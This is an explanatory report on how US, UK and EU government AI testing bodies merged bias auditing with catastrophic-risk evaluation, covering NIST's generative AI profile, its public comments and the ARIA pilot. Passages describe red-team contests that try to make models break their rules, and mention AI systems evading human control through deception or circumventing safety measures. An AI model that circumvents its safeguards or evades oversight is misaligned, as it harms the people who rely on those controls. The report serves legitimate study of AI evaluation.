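# How government AI testing bodies combined AI ethics and AI safety: NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

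## What are these bodies, and which two kinds of testing did they inherit?

Since 2023 several governments have run their own tests on powerful AI systems, most of them built by private companies. The United States runs its tests through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory founded in 1901, and a small AI centre inside it. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, a government research unit that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The European Union has the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The US centre, the UK institute and the EU office all began between November 2023 and February 2024, and each had to decide quickly what to measure.

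Before these bodies existed, AI ethics researchers studied harms that AI systems were already causing, such as bias, misinformation and intrusions on privacy, while AI safety researchers studied catastrophes that more powerful systems might cause. The new bodies took on both subjects and inherited considerable bad feeling between the two groups.

### A bias audit and a simulated cyberattack

The ethics tradition supplied harm-centred evaluation, which tests whether a system harms people or groups in ordinary use. Its standard method is the bias audit. An auditor collects cases with known answers, sorts them by the group of people they concern, runs the system on all of them and compares the error rates. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this with three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misjudged at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned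 men, but the worst misjudged 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure for each program would have hidden this gap.

Even this simple comparison depends on a judgement about which mistakes do harm. A program that screens benefit claims for fraud can flag an honest claimant or miss a dishonest one, and it can wrongly flag honest claimants at the same rate in every group while still missing fraud at different rates. To judge which mistake does the harm, the auditor needs to know how an office uses the program and what happens to the people it flags.

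The safety tradition supplied catastrophic-risk evaluation, which tests whether a model could contribute to mass harm, for example through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. The usual method is a dangerous-capability test. To test for cyberattack skills, researchers build a practice network, give the model a command line and a goal, and watch how far it gets. The model may have to map the network, find a software flaw, write code to exploit it, steal a password and move to the next machine. The testers count the steps it completes or estimate how long a task it can reliably finish. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the UK Parliament, the minister for AI reported the UK institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026). The newest models were well above that trend.

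The two traditions rely on different kinds of evidence. A bias audit, like a file of complaints or incident reports, documents harm that has reached people or will reach them once somebody uses the program as intended. A capability test, such as an attack on a practice network, harms nobody and establishes what a model can do. Testers have to infer the harm, because an attacker would also need to want to use that ability, get hold of the model and evade the defenders. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK institute, reflects this difference. Officials expected to study effects on society partly after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports. They argued that only governments were suited to run national security tests, since the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

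By 2023 the two groups were openly critical of each other. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and three colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored people whom AI was already harming. Many harm-centred researchers also suspected that talk of human extinction helped AI companies by advertising the power of their products and drawing attention away from how they used data and labour. Safety researchers objected that an audit describes a system that already exists, and that for something like an engineered pandemic the first incident report would come too late.

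Researchers trained to document harm tend to see capability results as speculation, while those trained to look ahead tend to see incident counts as outdated, so goodwill alone could not have settled the matter. Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, acknowledged this disagreement in her foreword to the founding paper, writing that some risks "already manifest as harms to people today", while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising".

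### Eight days in autumn 2023

The American and British governments committed to both kinds of testing within about a week. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee. In its launch statement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

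On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains both traditions. One of its eight guiding principles concerns equity and civil rights, and Biden cited hiring, housing and healthcare as areas where AI had deepened discrimination. The order also defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. NIST had 270 days to write guidance for developers. Its tasks included adding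 a supplement on generative AI to its existing risk framework and creating benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The compulsory part of Biden's order leaned towards catastrophic risk from the start, even though civil rights had a full place among its principles. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of dual-use models. Until NIST had written its testing guidance, those reports had to include any adversarial test results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication, but the list did not include discrimination. At first the duty applied to any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train,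 with a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The US centre followed on 1 November. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023) announced that the centre would be part of NIST and would support the department's duties under the order, in particular by evaluating the most advanced models. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the centre was also meant to cover algorithmic discrimination and privacy.

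That announcement coincided with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November, where governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the summit for Sunak, later told a House of Commons committee that the declaration covers both catastrophic risks, such as AI helping a terrorist build a bioweapon, and societal harms. According to the UK Parliament transcript, when the chair asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, Clifford answered, "I think it is a safety risk."

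Countries at the summit also agreed to what became the International AI Safety Report. The report surveys existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It is written by an international group of academics led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, lists bias and loss of privacy among the risks of general-purpose AI, along with biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

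The UK institute's founding paper came out on the summit's second day. In it, the government named four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or attackers could misuse, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. The plan devoted the area on society to the concerns of the harm-centred tradition, including biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination.

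### Names, masters and powers

The US centre has had three names, and the UK institute four if one counts the taskforces it grew from.

| Body | Name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| US centre | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| US centre | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |
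| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| UK institute | Frontier AI Taskforce | Later in 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| EU AI Office | European Artificial Intelligence Office | February 2024 |

NIST now uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean ordinary AI, although "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. President Donald Trump prefers the word to "artificial intelligence", and in September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to adopt it, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

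NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. It publishes measurement methods, standards and guidance that companies can choose whether to follow. The Commerce Secretary was responsible for enforcing Biden's reporting duty until Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The US centre survived, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI that June. According to the web page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate now rests on "voluntary agreements" with developers. It covers capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity,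 biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The British government created its institute by announcement, without an act of Parliament, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the institute answered to that department's secretary of state. In the founding paper, the government stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Its place in government has since become less clear. Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged the science department with the business department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Two months later the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, announced a new vice-chair for the institute in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair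 of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That hints at a move towards the offices that directly support the prime minister, though an announcement is weak evidence of who is in charge.

Britain may yet gain the power to compel AI companies to accept inspection and testing. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from October, raised the possibility of stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the same release, Narayan made a request of the companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Days later the government tabled a new clause for the bill. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to test their products.

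The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that enforces a law, the AI Act, which is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The office predates the Act. The European Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February. Negotiators had reached political agreement on the Act the previous December, and the Commission wanted preparations to start before its formal adoption. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise companies that provide general-purpose models, according to the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*.

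The EU AI Office sits within the European Commission's directorate for communications networks and technology, so it lacks the independence a separate agency might have. It develops tests for general-purpose models, especially those with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It also collects complaints, investigates possible breaches and prepares the Commission's decisions. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

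A testing body's legal powers affect how it tests. A company that gives a government laboratory access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and the laboratory has to consider that when choosing what to test and what to publish. An enforcement office worries less about access, but it has to tie each test to a legal duty, and its results may have to stand up in court.

### Four terms that both traditions need

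A testing body has to know what its results mean, which depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is claimed to measure. A multiple-choice virology exam, for example, measures recall of facts, and a model that passes it might still be unable to help somebody make a weapon. Harm-centred tests have the same weakness. Asking a chatbot whether it disapproves of discrimination shows what it will write about discrimination, but perhaps very little about how it would rank job applicants. Tests can also underestimate what a system can do, which British officials worried about in 2023. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices to support valid evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

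In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system break its rules. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. Biden's order defined red teaming as a structured search for flaws, with examples ranging from "harmful or discriminatory outputs" to the risks of misuse. Both traditions can use the method, since one tester can try to coax a racial slur out of a chatbot while another tries to get instructions for making a nerve agent. A successful attempt proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. If a red team finds nothing, the system may still have flaws that a more skilled team would find.

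Field testing fills part of that gap. Researchers observe people using a system for a realistic task to learn whether they notice a false answer, act on it or pass it on. This is one form of sociotechnical testing, which examines a system together with the people who use it and the setting in which they use it. In May 2024, NIST started a programme called ARIA for this kind of work, and planned test environments for studying both individual users and collective behaviour. Field tests are slow and need many participants, and nobody can ethically run one on a real attack.

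An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, set both the same task and give only one group the model. If 40 percent of the people with the model succeed and 25 percent of those with ordinary web search do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The comparison group is essential because a model that only repeats what any search engine would find adds no danger. Biden's definition of a dual-use model depended on this sort of comparison, since it covered models that would substantially lower the barrier for non-experts who want a weapon. Most capability tests examine the model alone, so they cannot measure this effect. An uplift study can, at least for a harmless stand-in task, but like a field test it needs human participants. Agreed methods are still at an early stage.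 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft of recommended practices, opened for comment on 24 November 2026.

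## How did NIST put bias and weapons risks in one document?

In January 2023, nine months before Biden's executive order asked it to consider weapons risks, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in general for organisations that build or use AI. NIST says the framework is meant to manage risks to "individuals, organizations, and society".

The framework divides this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation governs by deciding who is responsible for AI risk and how much risk it will accept. It maps a system by writing down its purpose, its users and the people it could affect. It then measures the risks it has found, and manages them by reducing them, accepting them or switching the system off. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot to summarise patient records might identify invented symptoms as a risk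 while mapping. It could measure that risk by comparing a sample of summaries with the records, and manage it by having a doctor check each summary.

The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and "fair with harmful bias managed". The list therefore already included both fairness and safety when Biden's order called for a supplement on generative AI.

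That supplement is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered AI 600-1. A profile applies the framework to one setting or technology. NIST released the final version on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page (2025).

### Who wrote the profile

NIST credits eight staff members and guest researchers, including Elham Tabassi and Reva Schwartz. The contact address belongs to its Information Technology Laboratory, not to the new US centre. The drafters drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 members that met online, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*.

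The working group kept to four topics: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where digital content came from). Neither bias nor weapons was a separate topic. This agenda clearly influenced the profile, where about a third of the suggested actions concern "information integrity", and many of those involve watermarks, digital signatures and similar tools.

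NIST posted a draft on 29 April 2024 and used a notice in the Federal Register (2024) to request comments by 2 June. The draft listed 12 risks and more than 400 possible actions, according to Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance* (2024). The final version still has 12 risks but only 212 actions.

Each action has a code that shows which of the four functions it belongs to, and tags for the risks it addresses. MS-2.6-007, for example, is the seventh action under heading 2.6 of the measure function. In it, NIST asks organisations to check regularly whether anyone could get around a system's safety measures. Its tags are weapons and information security. A tester interested in one risk can search the tables for its tag.

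### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

| Risk | What it covers | NIST's optional grouping |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hateful stereotypes, advice on self-harm or crime | Technical |
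| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | All three groups |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy computing | Societal |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance between groups, overly uniform output | Technical |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, undue distrust of it, emotional entanglement | Misuse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale | Misuse |
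| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, intimate images of adults without their consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly checked parts from other suppliers | Technical |

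The risks are listed alphabetically, so weapons come first only because CBRN begins with a C. The grouping in the last column comes from a footnote and draws partly on the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report. The groups are loosely defined (emotional entanglement with a chatbot counts as misuse) and aren't ranked.

NIST left organisations to rank the risks themselves. It advised them to measure the most significant risks first, keep their own hierarchy of risks and set their own minimum thresholds for releasing a system. The profile therefore gives testers a checklist without priorities or pass marks. Two companies could both follow it in good faith even if one spent its whole testing budget on bias and the other spent its whole budget on weapons.

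The framework's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, doesn't settle the matter either. A tester can estimate how often a hiring tool misjudges applicants by running it on a sample, but nobody has a comparable sample of AI-assisted biological attacks. If one tester puts the chance of such an attack at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, their risk estimates differ a thousandfold before either runs a test.

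Nicholas Garcia, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, expected companies to rank the risks according to commercial pressure instead. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) argued that companies would focus too much on intellectual property even without NIST's encouragement. Copyright law provides for set damages, so a company can estimate what infringement would cost. The harm from biased output is much harder to express in money, and much of it falls on other people. Garcia added that a company worried about copyright might train on a narrower range of data, which could make its model more biased. His argument about who bears the harm seems to apply even more strongly to weapons, since almost all the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the company.

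### Bias and weapons side by side

NIST defined the weapons risk as easier access to harmful information or "design capabilities" related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and other dangerous materials. Its definition of harmful bias covers systems that amplify historical and social prejudice, work worse for some groups or languages, or produce output so uniform that decisions suffer.

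Evidence of bias was already plentiful. When users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges, image generators under-represented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities. Some models had trouble avoiding a stereotype even when the user explicitly asked for something else. Language models could also perform worse in languages other than English and in certain dialects.

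The drafters described weapons as a risk that might arise "in the future". They cited research, including studies by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, which found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. They added that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment. They were more concerned about biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on scientific data and might help someone design a new harmful agent.

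The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which works on preventing pandemics and biological attacks, was less reassured by OpenAI's results in its comments on the draft. Experts with access to GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of attack planning, although the differences were not statistically significant. Because the study was small, its results are consistent with either a modest effect or none. The center also pointed out that no published study had measured how much help a model would give after being trained on virology papers. These objections were reasonable, and the findings NIST cited apply only to models available by early 2024.

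Both risks depend on a comparison with a world without the model, which for weapons means a comparison with a search engine. On bias, the drafters explain in a footnote that people can disagree about when a gap between groups becomes a harm, because they compare it with different things. The drafters therefore highlighted cases in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI system. Uplift studies use similar reasoning, and it could have given AI ethics and AI safety a shared way to measure harm.

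The suggested tests don't make much use of it. For bias, NIST recommended existing benchmarks such as Winogender, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. If a model interprets "he" correctly and "she" wrongly, that suggests gender bias. NIST also suggested red teaming with vague prompts such as "leader" or "bad guys" to see whom a model depicts. It also proposed field tests with members of different groups to estimate how often they encounter biased content. An organisation already using a system could have people mark demeaning passages in a sample of the system's output.

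For systems that inform decisions such as lending, NIST listed several standard fairness measures, which can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay it. A program that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people. It would satisfy "equal opportunity", which requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay, and "equalized odds", which also requires equal rates among people who would not. But it would fail "demographic parity", which requires the groups to have equal overall approval rates. NIST told testers to apply such measures "where appropriate" and left the choice to them.

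The weapons tests are far less specific. Of the 212 actions, 57 are tagged for bias, including 24 under measure, and 31 are tagged for weapons, including 9 under measure. Six of those nine are also tagged for bias and cover general tasks such as planning feedback exercises, checking training data or using Dioptra, a NIST test environment. The other three are to try out new ways of measuring risk, verify that a system properly handles requests for help with weapons, and check whether anyone could bypass its safeguards. None of the nine includes an uplift study or names a biology benchmark.

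Thirteen of the weapons actions come under govern instead. NIST advised companies to write a test plan before developing a highly capable model, to involve national security professionals and to prepare a plan for halting development. These actions specify whom to involve and when, but give very little detail about what the test should contain. One likely reason is that fairness researchers had been publishing benchmarks for years, while weapons testing was new and some of its details were too dangerous to publish.

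The counts are only a rough guide, because NIST applied the tags unevenly. It told organisations to document any risk they cannot measure but tagged that action only for information integrity, even though it also matters for weapons. The action on construct validity is tagged for bias, confabulation and information integrity but not weapons, although a virology exam needs that check as much as a test for hateful language does.

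### What the commenters changed

Organisations from both traditions took part in the consultation. NIST's published list of respondents includes METR, Apollo Research and other groups that study catastrophic risk, as well as the National Fair Housing Alliance, Queer in AI and the research institute Data & Society.

Safety-minded readers thought the draft treated weapons too narrowly. The draft called the risk "CBRN Information", and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected that this was both too broad and too narrow. It would include general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which add almost no danger, but might leave out a model that ran laboratory robots or coached a beginner through practical work. The center asked NIST to rename the risk "CBRN Capabilities" and to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately.

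The center also criticised four draft actions that focused on keeping weapons information out of training data. The developers of Evo, a model for designing genetic sequences, had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. But they also published the model's weights, and within a month of its release someone had trained it further on the shells of a class of viruses that infect people. A developer's choice of training data therefore offers little protection once others can retrain the model.

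NIST partly accepted the center's suggestions. It changed the name to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and added design capabilities to the definition, but kept the four kinds of weapon together. The final version still includes an action to check training data for weapons information, alongside actions on testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The wording on design tools became milder. The draft mentioned possible "risks to society or national security", whereas the final text calls for assessing the tools' potential for harm.

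The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, proposed a thirteenth category for misalignment, meaning that an AI system's goals or behaviour conflict with what people intend. The institute is a non-profit that has long warned of losing control of advanced AI. The draft had mentioned misaligned goals under human-AI configuration, but Barnett and Thiergart argued that misalignment needs its own tests because a system can pursue the wrong goal even when its user makes no mistake. The Center for AI Policy's *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* similarly objected that the draft omitted the risk of AI systems permanently escaping human control.

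NIST rejected both requests and removed misaligned goals from the definition of human-AI configuration. It wrote that it had not considered "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, and limited the profile to risks with existing evidence. This rule is defensible for a document meant for immediate use, but it uses only the harm-centred tradition's standard of evidence to decide which dangers count. The weapons risk met that standard because researchers had already tested for it, even though the studies NIST cited found little effect.

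MIRI had more success with individual sentences. The final version includes two of its suggestions almost word for word. One was that organisations review a system's safeguards in new circumstances and revisit their reasons for first judging it safe. The other was that they have protocols to ensure they can switch a system off, though NIST left out MIRI's warning that they might have strong incentives not to. MIRI also wanted regular tests of whether a system could itself circumvent safety measures, but NIST's similar sentence is about whether a system is vulnerable to circumvention.

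Civil-rights and ethics groups questioned whether generative AI needed its own list of risks. In comments that February, before the draft came out, the civil-liberties group CDT (2024) wrote that generative AI risk belonged within general AI governance. Commenting on the draft, the privacy organisation EPIC (2024) similarly asked NIST to treat the new risks as extensions of familiar harms. With a separate list, an office that uses both an older scoring program and a new chatbot could assess the same discrimination in two different ways. NIST kept the separate list but stated that the framework's general advice also applied to generative AI.

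EPIC also wanted a new category for the damage that synthetic content does to training data. NIST didn't add one, but the final text discusses a closely related problem, "model collapse", under harmful bias. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), also submitted in February, urged NIST to expand its sociotechnical work and involve communities that have historically been harmed. The final profile recommends field testing, which NIST was then preparing to try in its ARIA pilot, and feedback from affected communities. The working group had so many people that it would be hard to credit these recommendations to one submission.

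The draft had put toxic language and bias in one category, according to BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*. NIST then grouped hateful content with dangerous and violent content, which left a narrower category for discrimination and unequal performance. Garcia also seems to have had some influence, since he had called it infeasible to count every item of training data covered by intellectual property rights, and the final version does not include an instruction to do so. On the whole, commenters who suggested wording NIST could use had more influence than those who asked it to rethink its categories.

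### A separate guide to misuse

The US centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, released the first draft of a separate document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), on the same day as the final profile. It offers developers voluntary guidance on preventing people from using their models to deliberately harm individuals, public safety or national security, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Its scope would cover someone using a model to plan a chemical attack, but not a hiring tool that rejected disabled applicants without anyone intending it.

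The first draft set out seven objectives with practices for each. In its comments, the policy research group IAPS recommended rearranging them to follow the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis of incidents. SIIA, a software industry association, doubted that companies could yet measure misuse risk well enough to follow all the advice, and asked the centre to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

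A second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, said the draft incorporated many of its recommendations. The consultation ran until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). In a later update to the news story *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), Werner described the guide as still an active project in August 2025.

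NIST therefore covered both traditions in one document and also addressed each in separate ones. The profile put bias and weapons in the same list, under the same four functions, and recommended some of the same methods for both. The clearest example is its advice on red teaming, which covers exercises with members of the public, with specialists in fields such as medicine or cybersecurity, and with a mixture of the two. But only 14 of the 212 actions are tagged for both risks, and most of those concern procedure. The profile links to an earlier NIST publication for more detail on identifying and managing bias, while detailed work on misuse went to the US centre.

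This division meant that neither document covered loss of control. The profile excluded it as speculative, and the guidance on deliberate misuse would not apply to a model that escaped control without anyone intending harm. Biden's order had named evasion of human control as one of the dangers that define a dual-use model. NIST quoted that definition in a footnote to the profile, but it included the model's size and breadth of use and left out the dangers.

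## What did NIST learn from testing AI with ordinary users?

While NIST was finishing its generative AI profile, some of the same staff were preparing to try out the field testing that the profile recommends. Their programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), began in May 2024 in the Information Technology Laboratory. NIST (2024) said that ARIA partly fulfilled the instruction in Biden's executive order to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, and that it expected the programme to inform the work of the US AI Safety Institute.

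Most AI tests examine a model by itself. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) argued that this covers only the first step in a chain of events. A chatbot's false answer does damage only after somebody reads it, interprets it and acts on it. If a chatbot invents a bus to the airport, a traveller who checks the timetable loses a minute, while one who doesn't may miss a flight. A benchmark gives the same score in both cases. ARIA was designed to observe the later steps by giving people tasks to do with a chatbot and studying what happened.

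NIST tests only technology that its owners submit, so it couldn't pick the most popular chatbots. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot report that NIST published in November 2025 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues). A handful of volunteered applications can't show much about AI products in general, so the pilot is more useful as a trial of the method. NIST had also ruled out using ARIA for oversight or certification, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*.

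### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

NIST tested the applications at three testing levels. The simplest, model testing, checks that an application can do its job and that its basic safeguards work. An engineer typically ran a short script of prepared prompts. The three scenarios were about television, meals and travel, and their scripts had three, eight and five prompts respectively.

For the red teaming, NIST worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation. They ran an online contest in September and October 2024, in which participants tried to make three language models break their rules as often as possible. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security specialists and lawyers, among others, so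 the participants were probably not typical members of the public.

Some of the highest scorers took part in a second exercise at a security conference that October. They attacked office software and judged how useful NIST's generative AI profile was as a guide for red teamers. The government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises like this produce meaningful results and that other countries could run them. They are not neutral, since the group includes staff of Humane Intelligence and one of ARIA's designers.

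In the field tests, people used the applications normally. Each tester began with a "free play" session on any topic, such as a hobby. For each scenario, the tester then chatted with an application until they felt they had the information they needed. After each scenario, they filled in a questionnaire about how helpful, accurate and complete the answers were, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

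A field test can uncover problems that nobody thought to put in a script. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media that human testers can bring out effects, good or bad, that are "not known ahead of time" (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

### Harmless tasks in place of serious risks

NIST designed three harmless scenarios, each of which represented a serious risk from the generative AI profile. It could not responsibly ask volunteers to get a chatbot to reveal real medical records or instructions for growing a pathogen.

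| Scenario | What the user wants | Examples of failure | Serious risk it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series up to a chosen episode | Revealing later events, or withholding earlier ones | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Meals that suit a diet, an allergy or a preference | Including a forbidden ingredient, or withholding a suitable recipe | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
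| Pathfinder | A realistic travel plan | Inventing a landmark, or suggesting a drive from San Diego to Honolulu | False information that a system states with confidence |

These scenarios brought AI ethics and AI safety into the same trial. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) originally linked the TV spoilers to easier access to harmful information, "such as dangerous biological materials", and meal planning to weaker performance for some groups of people or for languages other than English. NIST's instructions for red teamers extended the spoiler scenario to cover personal and proprietary information as well.

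NIST has used stand-ins successfully before. Since 1996 it has tested programs that recognise speakers by their voices, using general telephone conversations instead of recreating the conditions of a bank or a call centre. This is reasonable because the program needs much the same skill in each setting. For ARIA, construct validity depends on whether an application needs the same qualities to pass the harmless test as to avoid the serious harm.

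Pathfinder is arguably the most valid test because it measures the risk itself. A model that invents a landmark is confidently stating a falsehood, but in a setting where mistakes do little harm. The error rate may not carry over to other subjects, though, because a model might invent facts more or less often about medicine than about tourist attractions.

Meal Planner resembles a test for bias only loosely. If a user tells the chatbot about a nut allergy and it then suggests almond flour, it has failed to follow an instruction. Discrimination often happens without anybody mentioning a group, for instance when a hiring tool marks down applicants with certain names. NIST's original plan for the field tests, which was to collect testers' demographic details and compare how different groups fared, came closer to measuring bias. That comparison would need many testers, and the published scores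 use responses from only 19, according to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the scoring method. If those 19 people were divided by age or ethnicity, one unusual conversation could determine a group's result.

TV Spoilers is the most doubtful of the three scenarios. It resembles the risk of releasing dangerous information in that an application must withhold something from a user who may word a request cleverly. But developers train models over long periods to refuse requests about weapons, whereas here a field tester told the chatbot which episode to stop at, so a model could give away every ending and still refuse to discuss nerve agents. The line is also much clearer for television, where an episode number settles what is forbidden, than for biology, which has no such cut-off and where the same fact can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

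Even a perfect spoiler test would leave out much of the weapons risk. It could show that a safeguard fails, but not how much the released information would help somebody build a weapon, which uplift studies try to estimate. Unlike a spoiler, which does its harm as soon as the viewer reads it, instructions for a weapon do harm only if somebody manages to follow them.

Schwartz and colleagues promised that each round of ARIA would establish how well its scenarios represented the underlying risks. The pilot's scores can't show this for spoilers or bias, because they come only from the harmless tasks. Researchers could begin with privacy, without endangering anyone, by giving several models invented patient records to protect. They could measure how often each model leaks the records and check whether the models that leak most also reveal the most spoilers. If the two rankings differed widely,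 the spoiler test would be a poor guide to privacy.

### Seven annotators and 508 conversations

NIST had human annotators judge the conversations. The design called for them to train on the scenarios and pass a test before they started. They were not told whether a conversation came from a script, a red teamer or a field tester, although an attack is often easy to recognise. They used reference material, such as details of a programme's plot, to help check whether an application had broken a rule. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations, according to an appendix to the pilot report (NIST, 2025).

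NIST mainly tested whether the application had violated a guardrail, a rule about what it may and may not reveal. NIST counted both releasing forbidden content and withholding permitted content as failures. This definition is sensible because an application could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing to answer anything.
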